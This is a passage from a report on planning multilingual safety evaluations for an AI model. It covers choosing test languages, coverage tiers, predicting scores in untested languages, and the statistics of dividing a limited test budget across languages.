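| XLM-R base | 11.0% | 56.8% | 13.0% | 13.8% | 7.7% |
| XLM-R large | 10.1% | 59.7% | 12.4% | 13.6% | 5.9% |
| Glot500-m | 14.4% | 54.6% | 16.8% | 13.9% | 9.6% |

Testing on the most used languages overstated accuracy by 26 to 50 points. MaxSum gave the most pessimistic estimates, as expected from a sample of extremes. The case for MaxMin over a random draw is much weaker than the case for it over the most used languages. MaxMin missed the true average by 1.7 points on average, about the same as the mean of the ten random draws. But a developer makes only one draw, and single random draws varied by a further two to four points, which favors MaxMin.

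The test was also easy to pass. Guessing among six topics would be right about 17% of the time, so these older models had failed in most of the languages, and almost any sample of mainly small languages would have produced a low average. Quality varied more in a second test, which covered translation into English from 89 languages written in the Latin alphabet. The average score was 32.7 over all the languages, 46.6 over the most used ones, 31.5 over those picked by MaxMin and 30.1 over those picked by MaxSum. Twenty random draws would not have changed the main lesson, which is to avoid picking the languages that everyone else picks.

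### Why language families are a poor guide

Language family is an imperfect guide to grammatical similarity, though many researchers try to get a diverse sample by taking one language from each of several families, such as Indo-European or Austronesian. Ploeger and colleagues found the closest grammatical match for every language in Grambank, and 32.42% of the matches came from a different family. Related languages can diverge over a few thousand years, and unrelated neighbours can come to resemble each other. Families also range in size from Niger-Congo, with more than 1,000 languages, to Basque, which is the only language in its family. Creoles do not fit neatly into any family because they grew out of contact between several languages.

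The same figure means that about two thirds of closest matches are within the family, so family membership carries some information, but using it to choose a sample helps little. With 20 languages, the average distance between pairs was 0.75 for both a random sample and one spread across families, compared with 0.84 for MaxMin and 0.86 for MaxSum.

### Which similarities matter for safety

Grammar may be the wrong thing to measure for a safety test. This work does not show that languages with similar grammar have similar failure rates, and Ploeger and colleagues warn that a sample is only as representative as the features used to choose it. Their selection methods work with any measure of distance between languages, so a developer can replace grammar with a measure better suited to safety testing.

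Zhang and colleagues looked for patterns in the extra difficulty that particular requests had in each language. One of the two main patterns loosely separated Chinese, Arabic and Italian from Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The split looks more like one of resource level than of ancestry, because Italian and Bengali are both Indo-European but fell on opposite sides, while Bengali, Swahili and Javanese come from three different families and fell together. Ten languages are too few to be sure, though.

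Writing systems may matter too. Akinode and colleagues found that models misunderstood requests in Amharic, which has its own script, much more often than in Hausa, although the two languages have similar resource levels. A sensible measure of the distance between languages would therefore combine each language's share of the general training data and of the safety training, its script and its grammar. The developer could also add the results of earlier tests. Similar failure rates on the same requests in the last three models are better evidence that one language can stand for another than any similarity in their articles or word order.

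By this standard, the seven languages in Anthropic's safety tests are a lopsided sample. They vary in script and grammar, but none is among the company's own examples of low-resource languages. Even good results in all seven cannot show how the model performs as training text becomes scarcer, which is the main thing to find out about Yoruba or Khmer.

### Three coverage tiers

The Frontier Model Forum suggested in July 2026 that developers sort languages into three coverage tiers, each with its own depth of testing:

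- A small set of high-priority languages gets full coverage. The criteria are the number of speakers, the presence of people likely to misuse the model, diversity of families and scripts, and the availability of resources.
- Additional languages get basic coverage.
- Low-resource languages get a minimum safety floor, together with some investment in research.

The Forum wrote this advice for evaluations of weapons and cyber risks. It gives no number of languages or tests for any tier, and no criteria for choosing between basic coverage and the floor. Counting available resources in a language's favor also makes the scheme partly circular. If languages get full coverage because good test data exist, those with the least data will stay at the floor, even though small open models are often weakest in those languages. A developer can avoid this by basing the tier on expected harm and treating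 missing data as work that testing requires, rather than a reason not to test.

The 51 languages of the invented assistant might then divide as follows:

| Tier | Languages | Share of conversations | How the developer chose them | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 15: English, the ten widely used languages and four smaller ones | 91% | Expected harm | Single requests and long conversations in all the main uses, with locally written prompts |
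| Basic | 12 smaller languages | 3% | Distance from the languages already chosen | Single requests in the riskiest uses, with a native speaker checking the results |
| Floor | 24 smaller languages | 6% | The remainder | A short probe for serious failures |

The four smaller languages are in the full tier because of their scores for ordinary use. Hausa would be one of them if a first small test confirmed a high failure rate for health questions. To fill the basic tier, the developer uses MaxMin, with the 15 languages as the starting sample, to add 12 of the remaining 36. These 12 are the least like the languages the developer already tests, so testing each one gives the developer new information. A language that closely resembles a tested one drops to the floor, even if it has more speakers than some in the basic tier.

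The floor languages account for 6 million of the assistant's 100 million monthly conversations, so they need some testing of their own. The tiers should change as results come in. If a probe turns up a serious problem in Sinhala, the developer moves Sinhala to a higher tier for the next round.

The tiers do not suit tests for deliberate misuse. The Forum wants these tests to be broader because attackers can exploit any language, however few people ordinarily use it. Even MaxSum only finds languages with extreme grammar, and the language with the weakest safeguards may have ordinary grammar. Sampling therefore cannot replace automatically screening many languages.

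### Predicting a score in an untested language

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict results in one language from results in others. It uses school mathematics because the right answer to a problem is the same in every language. The researchers turned 100 word problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and native speakers adapted these to 15 languages, with local currencies and units. The researchers then filled in each adapted template 20 times, which gave 30,000 questions, and tested several dozen open models on them.

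They then fitted a statistical model that estimates the chance of a correct answer from facts about the language model and the language. The language model's size mattered most, followed by the number of web pages in the language and whether the model reasons step by step before answering. Grammatical distance from English had about a third of the effect of the number of web pages. Together, these effects mean that a model with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English.

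The researchers tested the predictions by hiding one language at a time, fitting the statistical model to the other 14 and predicting each language model's score in the hidden language. The predictions were off by 5.98 percentage points on average. Assuming that a language model would get its average score from the other languages gave an error of nearly 10 points, so using facts about the language reduced the error by about 39%.

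A few questions in the hidden language could improve the prediction or make it worse:

| Templates tried in the hidden language | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.98 |
| 1 | 8.38 |
| 2 | 7.02 |
| 5 | 5.63 |
| 10 | 4.19 |
| 20 | 2.73 |

Using one or two templates made the estimate worse, probably because a single unusually hard or easy problem skewed it. Five made little difference, and ten clearly helped. Adding new templates helped far more than adding new versions of the same template. Going from 10 to 20 versions of each template reduced the uncertainty in a score by only 3%. A developer writing a short safety probe should therefore write many different requests instead of rewording a few.

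Some languages are harder for every model, and facts about the language explained 92% of that variation. The same facts explained only 23% of the variation that comes from a particular model being unusually weak in a particular language, which is the part a developer needs to predict for its own model. For example, Apertus-70B, a Swiss model, scored 23% in English when the prediction was 75%, and several large models did far worse in Estonian than predicted.

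Also, none of the 15 languages are from sub-Saharan Africa or South-East Asia. The method did well at filling gaps among languages such as Danish, Hindi and Ukrainian, but its accuracy for Hausa or Lao is unknown.

### Predicting from published papers

An outsider usually lacks such tidy data and has to work from what others have published. *LITMUS (RE)AGENT* (Mittal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents, all running on GPT-4.1, that search papers and compare languages to estimate a missing score. The researchers tested it on 1,500 questions about six tasks, including translation, programming and mathematics, while hiding some of the papers from it. On the half of the questions that asked for a score, its average error was 10.4 points on a 100-point scale.

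| Evidence available to the system | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Same language, same family of models | 9.4 |
| Same language, other models | 10.3 |
| Similar language, same family of models | 9.0 |
| Distant language, same family of models | 11.7 |
| Only other languages and other models | 11.9 |

Predictions based on a similar language were 2.7 points more accurate than those based on a distant one, which supports choosing test languages so that each untested language is similar to a tested one. But the system's predictions were off by more than nine points even when it had papers on the right language and model family. Published scores often differ because they come from different prompts, model versions and test sets.

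In mathematics, the system's error was 20.0 points, over three times that of Enevoldsen and colleagues. The models and tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that having matched questions in every language helps a great deal. In the other half of the questions, the system had to pick the best model or language from several, and it was right only 21.6% of the time, so an outsider could not rely on it to find a product's weakest language. Mittal and colleagues did not include safety among the tasks, and they recommend using such estimates to set priorities, not to replace testing when the stakes are high.

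A developer might use translation as a cheaper first check of how well a model works in a language. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) compared 14 models on nine benchmarks and found that a model's translation quality in a language was a good indicator of its performance on other tasks in that language. For Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, the typical correlation was about 0.9. The study recommends screening languages with translation tests, then following up with more specific ones. Safety needs separate testing because a good translation shows that the model understood a request, but not whether it would respond safely.

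### From mathematics to safety

A model's general ability in a language might help predict how safely it handles plain harmful requests, but mislead about adversarial prompts. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, found that models gave fewer unsafe responses to plain harmful requests in languages where they were generally more accurate (a correlation of −0.70). Under adversarial prompts, however, high-resource languages became relatively more vulnerable. Predicting safety from ability would also fail for a model like Grok, which did worst in English on one large set of harmful requests.

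The size of the errors is also a difficulty, because a developer may need to know whether a failure rate is 1% or 3%. An error of six points overstates the problem, though, because it is an average over scores that range widely, and errors in percentage points shrink near 0% and 100%. Odds are a fairer way to apply the result to safety. In the mathematics study, a model's unexplained strength or weakness in a particular language typically multiplied or divided its odds of a correct answer by about 1.8. If safety varied as much, a predicted failure rate of 2% would usually mean a true rate between 1.1% and 3.5%, but for about one language in twenty the true rate would be below 0.6% or above 6%. With 24 languages at the floor, the developer should expect about one such surprise and would not know which language it affected.

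Whether safety does vary that much is an open question. The closest evidence comes from the study by Zhang and colleagues, who hid each of their ten languages in turn and predicted which responses in it would be safe. They scored the predictions by AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen safe response in the hidden language was rated more likely to be safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Their statistical model averaged 0.875, ranging from 0.765 to 0.910 depending on the language. Predictions based only on each model's overall safety record scored 0.701.

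This means that a request that is hard to handle safely in nine languages will probably be hard in the tenth, which can help a developer pick the requests for a short probe. But AUC measures only whether the requests are ranked in the right order. If the prediction gave two requests failure rates of 1% and 5% when the true rates were 10% and 30%, the AUC would not fall because the order is correct, but the developer would badly underestimate the danger.

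Part of the 0.875 also comes from telling unsafe models apart from safe ones, as the 0.701 shows, which doesn't help a developer with a single model. The predictions were equally good with and without the term for requests that become unusually difficult in one language, because nobody can estimate that term for a language without testing in it. The predictions would therefore miss the added difficulty of a mistranslated or culturally unfamiliar request.

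Developers could settle much of this with data they already have. In the invented example, 27 languages get full or basic coverage. The developer can leave out each language in turn, predict its failure rate from the other 26 and compare the prediction with the real result. If the developer published the prediction errors, outsiders could judge how far to trust its claims about the remaining 24 languages.

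### When to run a short probe instead

A prediction is good enough for deciding which languages to test first, but it should not be the only evidence for a language when an error could change what the developer does. If the developer would withhold health advice in any language with a failure rate above 3%, a prediction of 0.2% leaves some room for error, but a prediction of 2% doesn't.

Some languages need a probe whatever the prediction. These include any language unlike those the developer has tested, such as the only one written in its script, because the prediction can't be based on results from a similar language. They also include any language in which people use the product for decisions about medicine or self-harm. The developer should run the probes again after any change to the safety training. For deliberate misuse, predictions can only determine which languages to test first,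 because attackers will look for the language where the prediction is wrong.

The probe needs more than the ten templates that helped in mathematics. If a model passes ten different harmful requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, using the usual 95% limit. Passing 100 lowers the limit to 3%. Suppose the developer predicts a failure rate of 2% in each of its 24 floor languages, sends 100 requests in each and looks more closely at any language with six or more failures. A language with a true rate of 10% would reach six failures 94% of the time. One with a true rate of 2% would do so less than 2% of the time, but across 24 such languages the chance of at least one false alarm is about 31%. Sending another 100 requests in the flagged language would usually show that the alarm was false.

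A true rate of 5% would trigger the closer look only 38% of the time, so a probe that doesn't trigger it rules out a severe problem but not a moderate one. The probe should also include some harmless requests to check that the model understands the language at all.

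## Dividing the test budget among the chosen contexts

Testing 100 requests in each of the 24 floor languages takes 2,400 tests, and the developer still has to test English and the other 26 languages. Suppose it has a budget for 10,000 graded responses in ordinary use and a separate budget for testing deliberate misuse. Dividing the ordinary-use budget by the usual statistical formula would give the most precise estimate of the failure rate across all conversations, but it would leave so few tests for each smaller language that the developer could miss a serious problem in one of them.

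### Equal, proportional and Neyman allocation

In stratified sampling, a researcher divides a population into groups that do not overlap, called strata, and takes a separate random sample from each. The invented assistant's conversations fall into three strata: English, the ten widely used languages and the forty smaller ones. Suppose their failure rates are 1%, 2% and 8%. The overall rate weights each stratum by its share of conversations:

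0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.1 × 8% = 2.0%

The smaller languages have a tenth of the conversations but account for 0.8 of those 2 points, or 40% of all failures.

The developer could give every language the same number of tests (equal allocation) or divide the tests by share of conversations (proportional allocation). Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, showed that neither is generally best for estimating an overall average. The best division also depends on how much the results vary within each stratum:

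tests in a stratum = total tests × (share × standard deviation) ÷ sum of (share × standard deviation) over all strata

When each response either passes or fails, the standard deviation is √[p(1 − p)], where p is the failure rate. It is small when nearly every response passes, so a few tests give a good idea of the rest.

| Stratum | Share | Failure rate | Standard deviation | Share × standard deviation | Tests |
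|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 | 1% | 0.0995 | 0.0597 | 4,634 |
| Ten widely used languages | 0.3 | 2% | 0.1400 | 0.0420 | 3,260 |
| Forty smaller languages | 0.1 | 8% | 0.2713 | 0.0271 | 2,106 |

*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) describes how to reach the same division one test at a time. If a stratum already has n tests, one more reduces the variance of the overall estimate by an amount proportional to (share × standard deviation)² ÷ [n(n + 1)]. The developer gives each new test to the stratum where it would reduce the variance most. English gets most of the early tests, but each further English test reduces the variance by less, so more of the later tests go to the other strata.

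The three methods compare as follows, if the developer splits each group's tests evenly among its languages:

| | Equal per language | Proportional | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 196 | 6,000 | 4,634 |
| Each widely used language | 196 | 300 | 326 |
| Each smaller language | 196 | 25 | 53 |
| 95% margin on the overall failure rate, in points | ±0.86 | ±0.27 | ±0.25 |

Neyman's method is only slightly more precise than proportional allocation, which would need about 11,560 tests to match it. Equal allocation is much less precise because it gives English, with 60% of the conversations, only 2% of the tests. But equal allocation can be more precise than proportional allocation when a small stratum varies widely. In *Sampling Techniques*, Cochran (1977) calculated how precisely a sample of 24 cities would estimate the total population of 64 American cities, divided into the 16 largest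 and the other 48. The standard error, which measures the typical error in the estimate, was 1.4 million people with proportional allocation and 1.0 million with 12 cities from each stratum. Equal allocation was more precise because the 16 largest cities differed so much in size.

Neyman's method has brought modest but useful gains in testing language models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, had a small model answer each exam question ten times and sorted the questions into five strata by how much its answers disagreed. When they tested a larger model, they drew more questions from the strata where the small model's answers disagreed more. Their method needed 15% to 28% fewer graded answers than a simple random sample to reach the same precision. On one benchmark, the average squared error was 84% of the random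 sample's with their method, and 91% with either equal or proportional allocation. They tested only questions with checkable answers, and grading a conversation about self-harm is much less clear-cut.

Neyman warned that a wrong adjustment can be worse than proportional allocation. The formula needs the standard deviations, which depend on the failure rates the developer is trying to measure. If the developer assumed that the smaller languages fail as rarely as English, at 1%, each would get 22 tests instead of 53, and the developer would be less likely to discover that the assumption was wrong. Automatic scores don't reliably solve this problem. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) used them to decide where to direct human grading and found that this could help or harm, depending on the test set and the model judge.

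### When tests cost more in some languages

Grading a Khmer response may cost several times as much as grading an English one, because few qualified reviewers are available. Cochran's version of the formula divides each stratum's weight by the square root of the cost of one test, and SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, the manual for a sampling program, gives the same rule:

tests in a stratum ∝ share × standard deviation ÷ √(cost per test)

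Suppose a graded response costs $1 in English, $2 in the widely used languages and $4 in the smaller ones. The 10,000 tests in the Neyman column would then cost $19,578. Under the cost formula, the same money buys 6,742 tests in English, 3,354 in the widely used languages and 1,532 in the smaller ones. The developer gets 1,628 more tests and a slightly better estimate of the overall rate, but each smaller language gets 38 tests instead of 53.

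The formula assigns fewer tests to languages with few reviewers, although these may also be the languages where the developer knows least about the model. Lowering the cost of testing them would often be better. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends Neyman's method to choosing among model judges as well as test cases, since a small specialised judge may be more reliable in some subjects than an expensive general one. A developer could use a cheap judge where human reviewers have confirmed that it works, and reserve its Khmer-speaking reviewers for tests in Khmer.

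### How little 53 clean tests prove

Suppose the model passes all 53 tests in Lao. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes every one of n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 53, p is 5.5%, so the model could fail one Lao conversation in 18 and still have a 5% chance of a perfect score.

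For larger samples, the limit is close to 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, and advised using it for more than 30 cases. Some software calculates a two-sided interval, which leaves only 2.5% for rates above the limit, so its limit is closer to 3.7 ÷ n, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. An outsider comparing two developers' limits needs to know which calculation each developer used.

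Solving the equation for n gives the number of clean tests needed to rule out a given failure rate:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Ruling out rates above 1% takes 299 tests per language, all with clean results. Forty languages would need 11,960 tests, which exceeds the whole budget even without testing English. With 10,000 tests, the developer could rule out rates above 1% in at most 33 languages. If it divided the tests equally among all 51, a clean result in each would rule out rates above about 1.5%.

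Running 299 tests is enough only if none of them fails. A language with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass all 299 only 22% of the time. To allow one failure and still rule out a 1% failure rate, the developer needs 473 tests, and to allow two it needs 628. It has to decide how many failures to allow and how many tests to run before testing starts, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it keeps adding tests until the result looks acceptable.

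At the assumed average rate of 8%, most of the smaller languages would have at least one failure. A language with that rate would produce about four failures in 53 tests, which is compatible with true rates from about 3% to 18%. The average could also hide large differences between languages. If 32 of the forty languages had a rate of 3% and the other eight had 28%, the group's rate would still be 8%. The allocation formula would give the same result as if all forty had a rate of 8%, because it treats the group as a single stratum.

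Even if each language were its own stratum, the formula would still assign more tests to languages with many conversations. It makes the overall average as precise as possible, but the developer also needs separate results for Lao, Hausa and Sinhala. Cochran advises treating any part of a population for which results of known precision are needed as "a 'population' in its own right". In a survey of Polish workers, Neyman saw a related danger in skipping districts where only 5% of people were workers. Together, those districts could contain as many workers as the others, with quite different family conditions.

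*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) finds a similar conflict between estimating and deciding. Neyman allocation can give few labels to the prompts that matter most for deciding whether to adopt a new version of a model.

### A minimum for every language

The simplest remedy is to guarantee each smaller language a fixed number of tests and divide the rest between English and the widely used languages by Neyman's formula. This costs surprisingly little precision at first:

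| Tests in each smaller language | Tests in English | Tests in each widely used language | Limit after a clean result in a smaller language | Margin on the overall rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 (Neyman) | 4,634 | 326 | 5.5% | ±0.25 |
| 100 | 3,522 | 248 | 3.0% | ±0.27 |
| 150 | 2,348 | 165 | 2.0% | ±0.32 |
| 200 | 1,174 | 83 | 1.5% | ±0.45 |

A minimum of 100 tests nearly doubles the number in each smaller language, yet the overall estimate is as precise as under proportional allocation. Little precision is lost because it changes slowly near the best division. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, an article on Statistics Canada's website, proves that there is a range of compromises between proportional and Neyman allocation over which precision changes little. But a minimum of 200 tests nearly doubles the overall margin of error, and a widely used language with twelve times the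 conversations of a smaller one gets less than half as many tests.

Morikawa and colleagues also recommend minimum quotas, because a method that aims only at a precise average can neglect small groups that matter for safety or fairness. The right minimum depends on what the developer wants to rule out. *FailureScope* (2026), a method for diagnosing the weaknesses of language models, sets its threshold at three tasks per group of similar tasks. A model that passes three safety tests could still have a failure rate of 63%.

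### Testing more where failures do more harm

A fixed minimum is the same whether a failure means a wrong homework answer or a wrong dose. To account for harm, the developer can multiply each stratum's weight by the average harm from one failure, using its estimates of severity and of the chance that nothing else catches the mistake. It should not use the full risk weight, which already includes the expected failure rate. The standard deviation also depends on that rate, so the formula would count it twice.

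Suppose a failure in a smaller language does four times as much harm as one elsewhere, because users there have fewer safeguards. The 10,000 tests then divide as follows:

| Stratum | Share × standard deviation × harm | Tests | Tests per language | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0597 | 2,840 | 2,840 | 28 |
| Ten widely used languages | 0.0420 | 1,998 | 200 | 40 |
| Forty smaller languages | 0.1085 | 5,162 | 129 | 413 |

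The model would fail about 481 of the 10,000 tests, or 4.8%. That is more than double the product's true failure rate of 2.0%, because over half the tests come from languages that together account for a tenth of conversations. The developer therefore has to reweight the results before publishing a failure rate for the product. It multiplies the failure rate in each stratum by that stratum's share of conversations and adds the three values. This is equivalent to counting each English test 2.1 times and each test in a smaller language about 0.2 times.

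Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased for any division of the budget, provided that every stratum has at least one test and the tests within it are a random sample. Random sampling is hard to achieve in a safety evaluation. If experts wrote the prompts to provoke failures, reweighting gives the failure rate on provocative prompts in the right mix of languages, not the rate in ordinary conversations.

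Reweighting also widens the margin of error on the overall rate to about ±0.30 points, a small loss of precision in exchange for more than twice as many tests in each smaller language. An outsider needs the number of tests and failures in each stratum to repeat the calculation, because the pooled 4.8% alone isn't enough to recover the 2.0%.

### Small probes first, then depth

The developer can avoid some of these trade-offs by holding back part of the budget until it has seen the first results. Suppose it begins with 3,000 tests in English, 200 in each widely used language and 60 in each smaller one. That leaves 2,600 tests, which it plans to use to retest any smaller language with at least five failures out of 60.

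If eight of the forty languages have a true failure rate of 28% and the others 3%, all eight are virtually certain to reach five failures, and about one of the other 32 will reach five by chance. The remaining tests would then be split among nine languages at about 289 each, enough to measure a rate of 28% to within about five percentage points. With Neyman's 53 tests, the margin would be twelve points.

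A lower threshold catches milder problems but leaves fewer second-round tests for each language. A language with a true failure rate of 5% has an 18% chance of reaching five failures and a 58% chance of reaching three. But with a threshold of three, about nine of the 32 languages with a true failure rate of 3% would also qualify for retesting, and each retested language would get about 150 tests instead of 289.

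The developer should estimate the rate in a retested language from the second round alone, because a high first-round result is often partly bad luck. A language with a true rate of 3%, for example, would be retested only if its first-round rate was at least 8.3%. The developer can estimate the overall rate from the first-round results in every language, because it set the number of first-round tests for each language in advance.

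Some researchers use a first round of testing to estimate the standard deviations in Neyman's formula. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI evaluations need a theory of capability, describes this procedure for individual questions. The developer asks the model each question a few times, measures how much the results vary, then uses the formula to divide the remaining budget.

This can badly misallocate tests if the first round is tiny and failures are rare. With ten English tests and a true failure rate of 1%, there is a 90% chance of seeing no failures. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the formula would assign English no further tests, even though English makes up 60% of conversations.

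Morikawa and colleagues simulated this problem with five strata whose error rates ran from 2% to 35%. The two-stage method's squared error was 4 to 38 times that of an ideal allocation based on the true standard deviations, while equal allocation's was only 1.4 to 1.5 times the ideal. A developer can reduce the danger by running a larger first round, or by adding one imaginary failure and one pass to each stratum before calculating its standard deviation.

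Their own method, TS-Neyman, updates the allocation after every test. It draws a random standard deviation for each stratum from the range consistent with the results so far, then runs the next test in the stratum where these draws imply the largest gain in precision. A stratum with few tests has a wide range of plausible values, so the method keeps testing it even if the first tests found no failures. In the same simulation, the method's squared error stayed within about 15% of the ideal. But it requires each result to arrive before the next test begins. A developer that hires a Burmese reviewer for one week can't easily work that way, and will usually do better with two planned rounds.

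Adaptive testing looks even stronger for finding harmful failures than for estimating their rate. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) tested agents on tasks that involved tools and users, and weighted each failure by its impact. With 50 trials, about 6% of the collection, its best adaptive method achieved 86.1% of the weighted discoveries possible with perfect foresight, compared with 24.9% when the trials were spread evenly. A developer with a week left before release would learn more from the adaptive search, but the failure rate in those 50 trials would greatly exaggerate how often the agent fails.

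### Borrowing strength from other languages

Results in one smaller language also carry some information about the others. Statisticians combine the two with a pooled estimate, which moves each language's own result toward the average for its group:

pooled estimate = (failures + k × group rate) ÷ (tests + k)

The number k sets how strongly the group counts. With k = 50, the group's rate counts as much as 50 tests in the language itself. These are the estimates for three languages with 53 tests each and a group rate of 8%:

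| Failures in 53 tests | Own rate | Pooled estimate, k = 50 | Pooled estimate, k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 7.8% | 7.6% |
| 15 | 28.3% | 18.4% | 26.2% |

The right k depends on how much the languages differ. A value of 50 suits a group whose true failure rates typically lie within about four points of the average. In the example where eight languages have a failure rate of 28% and 32 have a rate of 3%, the differences are much larger, so k should be about 6. Using 50 there would lower the estimate for one of the eight high-failure languages from 28% to 18%. Pooling makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it can most distort those for the unusual languages that a safety team most needs to find. Pooling only among languages that share a script and have had a similar amount of safety training should reduce the problem.

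Pooling can also make a clean result less reassuring. On its own, a language with no failures in 53 tests has an upper limit of 5.5% on its failure rate. If the developer believes that similar languages fail around 8% of the time, with the spread that k = 50 implies, the limit rises to about 7.4%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on events nobody has yet observed, argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and supports using all the available information in this way.

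If a language had no tests, its pooled estimate would come entirely from the other languages. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes the same limitation for individual prompts. When the budget is small, its adaptive method may leave some prompts untested, and their estimates then come only from the starting assumptions. On JailbreakBench, the method had tested every prompt once the budget allowed an average of four responses per prompt. A developer should therefore publish each language's own count of tests and failures next to the pooled figure, so readers can tell how much of the estimate comes from other languages.

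### Why repeated and translated prompts count for less

All these sample sizes assume that every test is independent, which is rarely true in practice. A developer short of Hausa prompts might write 60 and send each one five times. That gives 300 responses, apparently enough to rule out a 1% failure rate. But if the model handles a prompt safely once, it will probably do so again. The number of independent tests that the responses are worth is roughly:

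effective tests = responses ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of responses to each prompt, and ρ is the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 responses give about as much information as 100 independent ones, so a test with no failures rules out failure rates above 3% instead of 1%. If each prompt either always fails or never does, the 300 responses give only as much information as 60 independent ones.

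Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the same effect in translated questions. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 problems in ten languages each. The standard error was 0.86 points when Miller treated every question as independent, and 1.62 points when he treated the translations of each problem as one cluster. The 2,500 questions therefore gave as much precision as about 700 independent ones.

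*The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026), a study of translated Chinese benchmarks, shows how dependence between comparisons can make weak evidence look like a finding. Of its six comparisons, five pointed in the predicted direction and one showed no difference. If the five were independent, the chance of them all pointing that way without a real effect would be 3%. Because they shared the same questions, the study based its conclusion on a more cautious analysis that resampled whole questions, keeping all the results for each one together.

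Shared prompts are still useful for comparing languages. If the Hausa and English tests use the same requests, an unusually hard request affects both scores, so the difference between them is less noisy. Miller recommends paired comparisons between models for the same reason. Translating the same prompts is a disadvantage only when the developer wants an average over many languages or treats agreement between languages as independent confirmation.

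Using a single translation of each prompt also makes it hard to tell whether a result comes from the language or from the wording. *Clash of Languages* (2026) measured how a model's political answers changed across 16 languages, using one fixed translation in each. For climate change, only two phrases were translated. The study acknowledges that it cannot separate the two effects. A second translator's version of a Hausa prompt would help a developer do so, but more runs of the first version would not.

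Repeating prompts helps to find requests that a persistent user could exploit, but adding new ones is a better way to estimate an average failure rate. In an example from Miller, doubling the number of questions would halve the variance, while collecting two responses per question instead of one reduces it by a third. No number of repetitions could reduce it by more than two thirds.

### False alarms across many languages

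Suppose the model is as safe in all forty smaller languages as in English, and the developer compares each one with English using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The developer should expect two false alarms. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one would be 87%. But they all share the same English sample, so false alarms will tend to occur together when the English result happens to be unusually good.

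The simplest correction, which statisticians call the Bonferroni method, divides 5% by the number of comparisons. Each of the forty languages would then need a p-value of 0.125% or less, where the p-value is the chance of seeing at least so large a difference if none existed. Two other methods are less strict:

- Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 5% ÷ 40, the next with 5% ÷ 39 and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. Like Bonferroni's method, it keeps the chance of even one false alarm to 5%.
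- The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the languages it flags. It finds the last p-value in the sorted list that is no larger than its position × 5% ÷ 40, then flags that language and all those before it.

If the four smallest p-values were 0.05%, 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.4%, and all the others were above 5%, Holm's method would flag one language and Benjamini-Hochberg would flag four. A developer choosing languages to retest should retest all four, because a false alarm only leads to a few hundred unnecessary tests, while a missed problem may hurt people until the next evaluation. The developer should apply Holm's method to new results before announcing that its model is less safe in Sinhala than in English.

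Correcting for multiple comparisons can change conclusions even with very large tests. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for the 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer statistically significant, the largest of them 1.3 points. Pairing the models' answers question by question might have confirmed some of those gaps, but only the overall scores were public. A ranking of 51 languages with 200 tests each would be far less certain, so an outsider should give little weight to which language a developer ranks 20th and which 30th.

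Testing many languages also raises the chance of wrongly clearing at least one. With 299 tests, a language whose true failure rate is 1% has a 5% chance of showing no failures. If all forty smaller languages had that rate, about two would pass. To keep the chance of wrongly clearing even one of them to 5%, the developer would have to replace 5% with 0.125% in the zero-failure formula, which requires 666 tests without a failure in each language, or 26,640 in all.

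## Working with civil society and local experts

A model could pass 666 tests in every smaller language and still cause a harm that none of the prompts covers. To find the missing prompts, a developer needs people who know a place and the problems its residents face, such as nurses, legal aid lawyers, journalists and human rights groups. They can improve a test plan only if the developer consults them while the plan can still change and then acts on their answers.

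### What local partners know

Usage data show what a question is about but little of what is at stake for the person asking. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient whose gynaecologist tells her mother everything, and who wants to change doctors without making it awkward. A usage report would count her question under health, but a group that works with young women could explain why advising her to talk to her mother might make things worse.

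Partners can also warn a company about dangers its own staff would not recognise. Internews' *Safety at Stake* (2023), a review of how Meta works with local organisations on Facebook and Instagram, quotes a partner who had reported posts urging readers to "kiss" a named person. The partner explained that the phrase meant "kill him" in that place. A filter that looks for threats would probably miss it. A developer that learns of such a phrase early can write prompts asking its model for messages containing it.

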